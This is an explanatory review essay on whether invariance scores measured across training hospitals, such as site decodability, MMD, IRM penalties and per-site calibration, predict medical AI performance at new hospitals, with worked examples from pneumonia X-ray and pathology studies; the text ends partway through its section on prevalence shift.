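# Whether invariance measured across training hospitals predicts how medical AI performs at new hospitals

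## The problem of new hospitals and the argument from invariance

Medical AI models learn from existing hospital records, such as X-rays, tissue slides or blood results, each labelled with a diagnosis or an outcome. Many of the hospitals that later use a model supplied none of those records. Their scanners, patients and diagnostic practices differ from those in the training data, and accuracy often falls. Developers can test the model at the new hospital, but this requires labelled cases from that hospital, and they would like some assurance earlier. Invariance has been proposed as a source of that assurance. It means either that the model behaves alike at all the training hospitals or that a patient's hospital cannot be identified from the model's internal features. The question is how well such invariance predicts performance at a hospital outside the training data.

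### A pneumonia model at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital, and a patient-care network at Indiana University. They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. One version, trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together, reached 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on Indiana's patients.

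Each of these hospital systems is a site, also called a "domain" or "environment" in machine learning papers. NIH and Mount Sinai were training sites, and Indiana was an unseen site, meaning that its data were not used to build or choose the model. Site shift is any difference between sites in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which covers the images, the diagnoses, and how the two are related.

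The three sites differed in prevalence, patients and labelling. The share of cases with pneumonia (prevalence) was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's were all of outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's cases from radiology reports counted a case as positive when the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility. This was a looser standard than at the other two sites, so it probably accounts for some of the 34.2%.

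Because the prevalences are so far apart, the hospital alone predicts the diagnosis rather well. Zech and colleagues built a trivial model that ignored the image and ranked patients by the average pneumonia rate at their hospital. Its AUROC on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set was 0.861. The reported prevalences and test-set sizes roughly account for this figure. In about 73% of all possible pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and the model orders all of these pairs correctly. In another 25% or so, both patients come from the same hospital, so the model gives them equal scores, and AUROC counts each tie as half. Together, these pairs give an AUROC of about 0.86.

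A second network, which the researchers trained to identify the hospital from the image, was correct for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but other parts of the image were also enough. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each sufficient to identify the hospital with 95% certainty. Such features are shortcuts, because they predict the label at the training sites for reasons unrelated to the disease.

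The joint model's score fell from 0.931 on the pooled data to 0.815 at Indiana mostly because its ability to tell the two training hospitals apart had raised the pooled score. It scored lower within each training hospital than at Indiana, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Models trained on one hospital alone had done about as well at that hospital (0.802 at Mount Sinai, 0.750 at NIH), so pooling the data had barely changed how well the network separated patients inside a single hospital, which is the task a doctor there would want it for.

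An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of harm. It used five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each training site, and held overall pneumonia prevalence at 5% while varying the prevalence at each site. When both sites had 5%, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from the training sites and 0.732 at Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 at the training sites and 0.641 at Indiana. All four models trained on unbalanced cohorts scored higher at the training sites and lower at Indiana than the model trained on the balanced cohort. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals around its results overlap heavily, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

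AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank patients tolerably even when its probabilities are useless. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about one in five has the disease. A plot of observed against predicted rates should have a slope of 1. For the model trained at Mount Sinai and tested on NIH patients, the slope was 0.047, so pneumonia hardly became more common as the predicted risk rose. For the model trained at NIH and tested on Mount Sinai patients, it was 10.4. The AUROCs of those two transfers were 0.717 and 0.695, which are mediocre but not nearly as bad as the slopes.

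### How much models lose elsewhere

Pneumonia detection on X-rays is the best-known example of a wider problem. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025), which uses intensive-care records without images, starts from the observation that prediction models often get worse at new hospitals. The review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) reports that models predicting kidney injury in intensive care usually lose nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in AUROC on outside data. Only a third of the studies it covers tested models on outside data.

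Medical AI models vary a great deal in how much performance they lose on outside data. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained a small network to detect breast cancer metastases on tissue from one Dutch hospital and tested it on tissue from another, which prepared and stained its slides differently. AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.94. The review *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists brain-scan models that lost nothing on outside data and a voice model that fell from 0.98 to 0.78. The metastasis and voice models both started at 0.98, so that score alone could not have predicted which would lose more.

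Regulators do not necessarily wait for prospective results, and often rely mostly on whatever evidence exists before deployment. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices by December 2025. The review *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) could link 34 of them to a registered prospective trial.

### The argument

Models are usually trained on several sites by standard pooled training, which combines all the data and minimises the average error. Machine learning papers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Nothing in this method discourages shortcuts, so the model will use a hospital's metal token if doing so lowers the average error.

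Domain generalisation aims to train a model on several sites so that it works at an unseen site without any data from it. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud et al., 2021) defines the goal as finding the model f that minimises the largest expected error R<sup>e</sup>(f) over all possible sites e. Nobody can compute that maximum, because it covers hospitals from which nobody has data. Methods therefore use a computable substitute, which in many cases is agreement among the training sites.

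A token on the X-ray goes with pneumonia at one hospital but not at another, whereas clouded lung tissue should go with pneumonia at both. A model that relies only on patterns that stay the same across hospitals should therefore ignore the token and use the lung tissue. Methods often require invariance in the model's representation, the vector of features it computes from an input before its final prediction. *Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis* (Yoon, Oh and colleagues, 2023) describes the common approach as reducing the discrepancy among the training sites during training.

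From there it is a short step to treating sameness as a measurement that anyone can take of a finished model. An invariance score is any number for how alike a model's features, errors or predictions are across sites. A popular one is site decodability, the accuracy with which a simple classifier can tell the site of origin from the representation; here lower is better. The argument from invariance then runs as follows:

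1. The score measures the invariance that matters.
2. Invariance found across the training sites also holds at the unseen site.
3. A model that is invariant at the unseen site is also accurate there.

Conclusion: a good score is evidence, before deployment, that the model will perform well at the unseen site.

Because the conclusion is about evidence, the premises only need to hold often enough that a good score should raise one's expectations. The pneumonia study shows why each premise is needed. The joint model's AUROCs at its two training sites were 0.805 and 0.733, so a score that compared AUROC by site would have shown only a moderate gap. A score based on the model's features would probably have been very poor, since in the study's analysis of those features the hospital accounted for more of the variation than pneumonia did. The first premise concerns which of these scores captures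 the invariance that matters. The second concerns whether invariance across NIH and Mount Sinai extends to Indiana, with its outpatients and its own equipment. The third is needed to rule out models that perform equally poorly everywhere.

Few people state the argument this plainly, but *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (Zhang and Li, 2026) comes close to making all of it. Zhang and Li trained a model on health records from three hospitals, penalised it for features that identified the hospital, and tested it at a fourth. A linear classifier could identify the hospital from an ordinary model's features 72.1% of the time and from the penalised model's 39.7% of the time. At the fourth hospital, AUROC was 0.819 for the ordinary model and 0.842 for the penalised one, and calibration also improved. Zhang and Li take this as support for suppressing hospital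 information. The support is thin, because they tested at only one held-out hospital and reported no confidence intervals. They also compared, in effect, only two levels of decodability, which is too few to show whether the lower decodability caused the gain or merely accompanied it.

Scores of this kind have spread furthest in pathology, where developers build diagnostic tools on the features of foundation models, large networks pre-trained on huge numbers of tissue images. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) introduced a "robustness index" as a step towards clinical adoption. The index compares how strongly biology and medical centre organise a model's features. Models that identified cancer type well also tended to identify the centre well, so they doubted whether the accuracy would carry over to new centres.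 In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) turned a revised index into a public benchmark, found deficits in all 20 models tested, and called robustness evaluation essential before clinical use.

The Berlin research institute BIFOLD, where several of these researchers work, reports that the hospital can be identified from such models' features with 88 to 98% accuracy. It describes one model that labelled a clearly malignant patch of tissue as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue. The researchers hope the check will become routine before any such model informs decisions about patients. Developers have begun to publish their results on it. *Atlas 2*, subtitled "Foundation models for clinical deployment" (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026), reports robustness scores beside accuracy.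 On one set of lymph-node images, its model has a robustness index of 94.0 out of 100, compared with 1.9 for the weakest model tested.

Most of this work shows that models with poor invariance scores make dangerous mistakes, and uses this to argue that developers should check their models. This doesn't establish that a good score should reassure a hospital. How reassuring a good score is depends on how often models that make dangerous mistakes still score well.

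### Ranking, size and minimum

"Evidence of good performance" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

A hospital choosing among five models might hope only that their invariance scores rank them correctly, so that the best-scoring model will do best on its patients. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) makes a version of this ranking claim. The researchers compute a score from a foundation model's features before anyone fits a diagnostic model on top. The score ordered 20 models by how much accuracy they lost when the researchers planted a shortcut in the training data, but the ordering was less reliable at centres outside the training data. The researchers also ranked models by loss relative to each model's own starting accuracy, so a model could come first and still be less accurate than its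 rivals at the new centre. They state that the score does not replace external validation.

The hospital may want to know how much performance each model will lose, as well as how the models rank. A score can rank three models correctly whether they lose 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 of AUROC or 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Predicting the size of the drop requires a stable relation between score and loss, with a known margin of error, that holds at hospitals not used to estimate it. It also requires an agreed baseline. The pneumonia model's AUROC at Indiana was 0.116 below its combined figure of 0.931, but no lower than its results within either training hospital.

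The claim a safety officer would care about most is that a good score guarantees performance at a given hospital will not fall below a stated level. An average relation between score and performance cannot support this guarantee, however tight it is, because the guarantee must also hold at hospitals where the model does much worse than the score predicts. The level must also be stated in a measure that matters for the use. The joint model had an AUROC of 0.815 at Indiana, but at a threshold that caught 38 of Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, it also flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia, and only 1.3% of the patients it flagged had the disease. That threshold was set using Indiana's own labelled cases, which a hospital relying on an invariance score would not have.

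An exact forecast of how much accuracy each model loses at a new hospital, combined with its accuracy at the training hospitals, would give both a ranking of the models and a minimum accuracy for each. But a perfect ranking would not show how much accuracy the best model will lose, and a guaranteed minimum that every model meets would not help anyone choose among them. Experiments on invariance scores therefore need to test the three claims separately. A rank correlation across many models tests whether the scores rank models correctly, errors in forecasting the loss at new hospitals test whether the scores predict its size, and the worst results among high-scoring models at many unseen hospitals test whether a high score guarantees a minimum.

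## What invariance across sites can mean and how it is measured

The first premise of the argument from invariance is that the score measures the kind of invariance that matters. Researchers use "invariance" for at least five conditions, and a model can meet some while failing others. A good score therefore means little unless the developer says which condition it tests.

In a hypothetical example that distinguishes the conditions, two hospitals have 1,000 patients each. The model's representation of each patient is a single feature, whether the lung has a shadow. The model predicts an 80% risk of pneumonia for patients with a shadow and a 20% risk for those without one.

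| | A: pneumonia | A: no pneumonia | B: pneumonia | B: no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 400 | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| No shadow | 100 | 400 | 20 | 720 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 100 | 900 |

At both hospitals, the shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. The hospitals differ only in prevalence, which is 50% at A and 10% at B. In the formulas below, x is the image, y is the diagnosis (1 for disease, 0 for none), z is the representation and e is the site.

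### Equal feature distributions

The plainest condition is that the features have the same distribution everywhere:

p<sub>e</sub>(z) is the same for every site e.

This kind of invariance means that nobody could tell from the features which hospital a patient attended. The invented hospitals don't meet this condition, because 50% of A's patients have a shadow and only 26% of B's do.

Site decodability measures this failure. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) fit a logistic regression that predicts the site from the features, test it on held-out samples, and subtract the accuracy of random guessing, 1/n for n sites, from its accuracy. On the invented data, the best site classifier predicts "A" when there is a shadow and "B" when there is none. It is right for 500 + 740 of the 2,000 patients, or 62%, which is 12 points above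 chance. The chance level depends on how the patients are divided among the sites. The hospital could be predicted from the features of Zhang and Li's penalised model 39.7% of the time, which is about 6 points above chance if the three hospitals were equally large. If one hospital had supplied 40% of the patients, always naming that hospital would have done as well.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) uses a rescaled version for two sites called the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the site classifier's error on held-out data. The distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors. For hospitals A and B it is 0.48.

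Other scores compare the distributions without a classifier. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two patients' features are. For n patients with features a<sub>i</sub> at one hospital and m patients with features b<sub>j</sub> at another, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard unbiased estimate of its square:

1/(n(n−1)) Σ<sub>i≠i′</sub> k(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i′</sub>) + 1/(m(m−1)) Σ<sub>j≠j′</sub> k(b<sub>j</sub>, b<sub>j′</sub>) − 2/(nm) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> k(a<sub>i</sub>, b<sub>j</sub>)

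The first two terms are the average similarity between patients within each hospital, and the last is twice the average similarity between patients from different hospitals. If the features don't depend on the hospital, the result is zero on average.

Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together. *Deep CORAL* (2016) defines the distance as

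‖C<sub>A</sub> − C<sub>B</sub>‖² / (4d²),

where d is the number of features and the double bars mean that one squares every entry of the difference and adds them up. The version in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), a widely used benchmark, also matches the means. CORAL is blind to any difference that leaves means and covariances alone. MMD can be zero for different distributions too, as *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) points out, unless the kernel has a property called "characteristic". With a simple linear kernel, for instance, MMD compares only the means.

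Developers can add either distance to the training error as a penalty, and the resulting training methods are also called MMD and CORAL. Ganin and colleagues' domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) instead trains two classifiers on the same features, one to predict the diagnosis and the other to predict the site. A "gradient reversal layer" between the features and the site classifier passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the corrections that travel back from the site classifier to the layers that compute the features. As a result, the site classifier keeps improving while the features change to make the site harder to predict. Ganin and colleagues designed DANN for one labelled source of data and one unlabelled target. With several training hospitals, the site classifier learns to tell them apart.

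High decodability doesn't prove that a model uses the site in its predictions. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) takes an ordinary image classifier with 512 features, appends a code for the image's source to those features, and forces the final layer to ignore the code. The source can then be decoded perfectly from the features, but every prediction is unchanged. The robustness index for pathology models is related to decodability scores.

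### Equal feature distributions within each diagnosis

A weaker-sounding condition compares like with like:

p<sub>e</sub>(z | y) is the same for every site e and each diagnosis y.

Invariance can also mean that the model's features have the same distribution at every hospital when patients with and without pneumonia are considered separately. Hospitals A and B meet this condition exactly, although they fail the condition that their overall distributions match. Each overall distribution is a mixture of the distributions for the two diagnoses, so when those match across hospitals, only a difference in prevalence can make the overall distributions differ.

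Features can also match across sites overall but differ within each diagnosis. Galstyan and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the model represents sick patients at one hospital the way it represents healthy patients at another, and vice versa. A site classifier that ignores the diagnosis would not detect this difference, so Galstyan and colleagues also fit separate site classifiers within each diagnosis and average the results. The corresponding training method is class-conditional DANN, which equalises p(z | y) across sites.

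This score requires diagnoses for all the patients, and it can also be misleadingly high when most of them come from one hospital. Of the 600 invented patients with pneumonia, 500 attended hospital A, so a classifier that always predicts "A" is right for 83% of them without using any feature. The score must give each hospital equal weight, as Galstyan and colleagues' formula does, which lowers this classifier's result to 50%.

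### The same best classifier at every site

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) concerns what the features imply about the diagnosis. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible at every site. For the usual loss functions this amounts to the condition that

E<sub>e</sub>[y | z] is the same for every site e,

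for all feature values that the sites have in common. Patients with the same features run the same risk of disease wherever they are treated. Hospitals A and B fail. A shadow means an 80% risk at A, but at B only 80 of the 260 patients with a shadow have pneumonia, or 31%. Without a shadow the risks are 20% and 3%.

An example from Arjovsky and colleagues has the opposite pattern. X<sub>1</sub> causes Y, and Y causes X<sub>2</sub>. The variance of X<sub>1</sub>, and of the noise in Y, is 10 at one site and 20 at the other. Predicting Y from X<sub>1</sub> gives a coefficient of 1 at both sites, while predicting it from X<sub>2</sub> gives 0.952 at the first and 0.976 at the second. X<sub>1</sub> is therefore the feature to keep, but its variance differs between the sites, so a method that requires equal feature distributions would penalize its use. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason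 and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical version in which the share of smokers can differ between hospitals while smoking has the same relation to lung cancer in all of them.

Checking the condition in full would mean finding the best classifier at each site, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a shortcut, IRMv1. It multiplies the model's outputs by a number w, which is 1, and asks whether a small change in w would reduce the error R<sup>e</sup> at site e. The penalty is the squared slope, added up over the training sites:

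Σ<sub>e</sub> ‖∇<sub>w|w=1</sub> R<sup>e</sup>(w · Φ)‖²,

where Φ now stands for the whole model. To estimate it without bias, they compute the slope on two separate random batches of patients from the same site and multiply the two results. Squaring a single noisy slope would make the penalty look too large.

A penalty of zero is weak evidence of invariance, because the penalty can be zero even when the same finding means quite different risks at different hospitals. This happens with the shadow in the invented model, whose penalty is exactly zero at both hospitals when w multiplies the log-odds of its 80% and 20% risks. At B the model predicts 208 cases of pneumonia among the patients with a shadow, where there are 80, and 148 among the patients without one, where there are 20, so it predicts 128 too many in each group. Raising w slightly would push the 80% up and the 20% down, which would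 increase the loss in the first group and reduce it in the second by the same amount, so the slope is zero.

The numbers in that example are invented and symmetrical, but Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found the same weakness without any difference in prevalence. They used two yes-or-no features. One disagrees with the label 10% of the time at every site, and the other, the shortcut, disagrees 20% of the time at one training site and 25% at the other. The truly invariant predictor and a second predictor that uses the shortcut both have an IRMv1 penalty of zero. The second has the lower training error, so IRMv1 selects it. At a test site where the shortcut disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the loss is 0.18 for the invariant predictor, 0.28 for standard pooled training and 0.38 for the predictor IRMv1 selects.

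### Equal error at every site

Risk extrapolation compares the errors themselves. Its condition is that

R<sup>e</sup>(f) is the same for every site e,

or in medical terms, that the model's mistakes are equally costly on average at every hospital. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced the training method V-REx, which adds the variance of the site errors to the training error. The same variance, computed on held-out patients, is the score. One of the methods in the clinical benchmark by Zhang and colleagues penalises the standard deviation instead.

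If the invented model diagnoses pneumonia whenever there is a shadow, it is wrong for 200 of the 1,000 patients at each hospital. The variance of its error rate across hospitals is therefore zero, a perfect score, even though its predicted risks are far too high at B.

Requiring equal error across hospitals can also penalise a model that uses only reliable features, because one hospital may have harder cases. Wong and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits in which the digit's shape is the reliable feature and its colour is the shortcut. They made the labels of some digits noisier than those of others. When every site had the same mix of digits, the V-REx penalty (in thousandths) was 0.0 for a predictor that used only shape and 5.4 for one that used only colour. When the mix differed between sites, the penalties were 1.1 for shape and 0.4 for colour, so choosing the lower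 penalty would have selected the colour predictor. Wong and colleagues propose reweighting the cases before comparing errors, so that the sites have the same mix of reliable features. This changed the penalties to 0.0 for shape and 0.8 for colour. But the reweighting requires the distribution of the reliable features, and a developer who already knew which features were reliable would not need the penalty. Wong and colleagues therefore have to estimate the distribution during training.

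V-REx may also equalize error across sites by raising it at the site where the model does best. Its inventors accept that this is sometimes necessary, since the model may do so well there because it relies on a shortcut. They also concede that the method cannot distinguish a poor fit from inherently uncertain cases, and that it can make predictions equally bad everywhere.

### Calibration at every site at once

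A model f that outputs probabilities is calibrated at every site if

E<sub>e</sub>[y | f(x) = α] = α for every site e and every predicted probability α.

Invariance can mean that predicted risks match observed rates at each hospital separately, not just in the pooled data. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, proposed this as a measurable stand-in for performance at unseen sites. Suppose that, of the patients a model gives a 90% risk, 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. The features behind that prediction are then related to illness differently at the two hospitals, which suggests that the model relies on something unstable.

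Calibration at every training site is close to IRM. Wald and colleagues proved that a model calibrated this way meets IRM's condition when its output is treated as the representation. Conversely, a model whose output meets the condition can be calibrated at every site by adjusting its probabilities in the same way at all of them.

Calibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed rates across groups of patients with similar predictions, weighted by group size. Wald and colleagues average this error over the training sites. The invented model's error is 0 at A and 0.256 at B.

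That figure depends on grouping patients by their predicted risk of disease. Wald and colleagues describe another version of calibration error, which compares the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to the diagnosis it rates most likely) with how often that diagnosis is right. The invented model has 80% confidence for every patient and is right for 80% of patients at each hospital, so this version gives a calibration error of zero at both. Grouping by predicted risk is the appropriate version when prevalence differs between hospitals.

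They suggest three uses. A developer can choose the model with the lowest average calibration error among those that are accurate enough. A developer can also rescale a finished model's probabilities to limit miscalibration at the training site where it is worst, or penalise miscalibration at each site during training, a method they call Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE).

In one experiment, calibration error at the training sites predicted accuracy at an unseen site very well. Wald and colleagues trained 300 models on coloured digits, 100 each with standard pooled training, IRM and CLOvE, and computed each model's average calibration error and IRMv1 penalty on held-out data from the training sites. Calibration error had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy at the unseen site, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. However, the digits suit the theory unusually well. The two labels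 are about equally common at every site, and the sites differ only in how closely colour follows the label, which also varies among the training sites.

Their medical test used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images from five hospitals. Standard pooled training reached 66.7% accuracy at the unseen hospital, and fine-tuning with CLOvE raised this to 75.8%. Models with lower calibration error at the training hospitals tended to be more accurate at the unseen one. However, the test included only one unseen hospital, and the accuracy of standard pooled training had a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four runs.

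Simple rescaling accounts for half of the gain. It raised accuracy to 71.2%, whether Wald and colleagues rescaled on the pooled data or focused on the worst training hospital. This rescaling never reverses the order of two patients' scores, so the improvement must come from a better cut-off for calling a sample cancerous. Pooled rescaling worked just as well, so this half of the gain cannot be credited to calibrating at each hospital separately.

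A model that gives every patient the hospital's average risk is perfectly calibrated there but cannot distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, so Wald and colleagues also require a minimum accuracy. Their guarantee that a calibrated model ignores shortcuts applies to linear models with unlimited data. In the version for diagnoses, it requires more than twice as many training sites as shortcut features, so ten such features would require at least 21 hospitals. It also assumes that the site affects the diagnosis only through causes the model can observe. They describe the theory as a motivation for using calibration in practice, not a full justification.

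### How a score can be wrong

Even a developer who has picked the right condition can get a misleading number. The best-documented problem is a site classifier that misses a signal that is there. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), a network learned to hide a personal attribute of the writers from a DANN-type adversary, whose accuracy fell to 49.0% (chance was 50%). A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data after the features had stopped changing, reached 56.0%. In *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (2018), a probe on the frozen network recovered all of the supposedly suppressed information. The paper's explanation is that the features kept shifting during training, so the adversary could never catch up. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*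 (2026) reports similar leaks from models that predict age, and traces them to adversaries with too little capacity and attributes that correlate with the target.

The adversary's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of invariance. *Exploiting Multiple EEG Data Domains with Adversarial Learning* (2022), a study of brain-wave recordings from several datasets, uses a better check: it reports the adversary's accuracy alongside that of a separate classifier fitted from scratch after each pass through the data.

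How strong the site classifier should be is debatable. Galstyan and colleagues use the same type of classifier for the site as for the diagnosis, usually a linear one, arguing that site information does no harm if the diagnostic layer cannot use it. That is reasonable for a finished model but less so for a foundation model, because other developers may put a more flexible classifier on top of its features. Reporting results for both a linear and a flexible site classifier takes little extra work.

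Having the same patients in the training and test data can make a model look either less or more invariant than it is. Camelyon17, for example, consists of some 450,000 small patches, many from the same slide. If patches from one slide are in both the site classifier's training data and its test data, the classifier can match the slide to its hospital, so the features seem to contain more information about hospitals than they do. Scores based on errors or calibration are distorted the other way if the test data include patients the model itself was trained on. The model does well on those patients at every hospital, so it looks more invariant than it is. Keeping all of a patient's data in the same split prevents both problems.

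The same thing happens when developers compute a score on the data they used for training. A large network can fit every training label with near certainty. Its error is then close to zero at every site, and so are the variance of those errors, the calibration error and the IRMv1 penalty, whatever shortcuts the network uses. A meaningful score therefore requires, at a minimum, held-out patients from the training sites.

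Small sites make all the scores noisy and bias some of them. With 50 test patients and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of 4 points, so two hospitals with the same true error rate can easily seem to differ. A simpler estimate of MMD is biased upward because it includes each patient's similarity to themselves, and this can make hospitals seem unusual only because they are small. Under a common kernel, the expected estimate of squared MMD between two hospitals with identical feature distributions can be up to about 0.1 with 20 patients each, against 0.002 with 1,000 each. *FastMMD* (2014) gives the exact correction.

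A site classifier errs the other way. With few patients and hundreds of features, it learns mostly noise, so its held-out accuracy stays near chance and the features look invariant even if they are not. Kernel-based statistical tests also get worse at detecting differences as the number of features grows, as the title of *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions* (2014) indicates. A test that finds no difference between two small hospitals is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

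Features that barely vary will pass almost any test of equal distributions. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) warns that minimising the CORAL distance alone might produce degenerate features. Dividing every feature by 10 cuts that distance by a factor of 10,000 but removes no information. Galstyan and colleagues saw features collapse under strong penalties, with most samples mapped to nearly the same point and high error even at the training sites. Standardising the features before measuring distances removes the effect of scale, and reporting accuracy at the training sites reveals collapse.

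The last problem is that the site label usually stands for several things at once. In *How Reliable Are Out-of-Distribution Generalization Methods for Medical Image Segmentation?*, Sanner, González and Mukhopadhyay (2021) trained networks to outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain, on scans from three datasets. One covered healthy adults and patients with schizophrenia, another older people with and without Alzheimer's disease, and the third healthy young adults. Age and illness change the shape of the hippocampus, so a classifier that tells these datasets apart may be detecting the scanner, the patients' age or their illness. In pathology, the label can combine the scanner, the stain and the patient population. A decodability figure cannot separate these, and a model that removes all of them may lose information about anatomy that it needs. The label can also be too coarse. If a hospital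 uses two scanners, a score that compares hospitals will not show whether the model treats images from the two scanners alike.

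## How hospitals differ and which invariance survives each difference

Whether a condition that held across the training hospitals also holds at a new one depends on how the new hospital differs. A new scanner, lower disease prevalence and a looser definition of pneumonia can all make a model less reliable, but they break different conditions. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) classified such differences by which step in producing the data had changed. Using their scheme requires first knowing whether the label is a cause or an effect of the image.

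Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the biopsy result. The cancer causes the mole's appearance, so a model that predicts the biopsy result from the photograph infers a cause from its effect, which they call "anticausal" prediction. But editing the photograph could change a dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" if the dermatologist reached it by looking at the photograph. In that case the image causes the label, and the prediction is "causal". Forecasts are often causal too, such as predicting a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. Labels taken from radiology reports are hard to classify because the radiologist may also have seen the patient's blood tests.

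The direction of causation matters because a cause can become more or less common without changing how it produces its effects. If disease causes the image, the disease can become rarer while still looking the same, so p(x | y) stays fixed. If patients' characteristics cause the outcome, a hospital can have older patients while the risk at each age stays the same, so p(y | x) stays fixed.

### Scanners and stains

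When only the equipment or the staining changes, the same tissue produces a different image. Castro and colleagues call this acquisition shift, and it can occur with either direction of prediction. The argument from invariance is strongest here. Nothing about the patients has changed, so all five conditions from the previous section still hold unless the model's features depend on the scanner or stain, in which case any of the five can fail. Scores from the training sites test for this dependence only on the machines and stains used there.

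The cleanest experiments use the same patients under every condition. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) digitally recoloured tissue slides from 738 patients with colorectal cancer to imitate four staining conditions. They ran 306 models that detect microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair in the tumour. The gap between a model's best and worst AUROC across the original and recoloured slides ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. More accurate models tended to have smaller gaps, but the correlation was only −0.28, so accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Real differences in slide preparation can also alter the tissue's structure, which recolouring does not change.

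*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a similar experiment, in which researchers scanned the same slides on different devices. AUROC stayed largely stable, but calibration shifted with the scanner.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, covered more kinds of image but with less control. They used seven public datasets, trained models on images from one manufacturer or group of manufacturers, and tested them on images from another. The average loss in AUROC was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-rays and 0.02 for CT. They attributed the smaller loss for CT to its being more standardised. The MRI average is high largely because of one prostate model, whose AUROC fell from 0.791 on Siemens scans to 0.505, about the level of guessing, on other scans. Without that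 model, the average MRI loss is 0.034. The X-ray figure averages only two transfers within one dataset, with losses of 0.018 and 0.116. The machines had also scanned different patients, so scanner differences may not explain all of these losses.

A measured distance between sites can fail to reflect a large drop in performance. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested models that find dividing cells in breast cancer tissue. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct. F1 averaged 0.683 on images from the scanner used in training and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. A measure derived from the proxy A-distance did not reflect this drop, possibly because the differences that separate two scanners' images are not the ones that matter for finding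 dividing cells.

### Prevalence

In a pure prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same. Machine learning papers, including *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), often call this "label shift". That term is easy to misread as a change in how doctors label cases.

In a prevalence shift, as in the invented example of the two hospitals, features have the same distribution within each diagnosis at both hospitals. Their overall distribution differs, however, as does the best classifier, and a model calibrated at one hospital is miscalibrated at the other. AUROC stays the same because the model's scores keep the same distribution within each diagnosis. Average error usually changes, unless the model errs equally often on ill and healthy patients, as the shadow model did.

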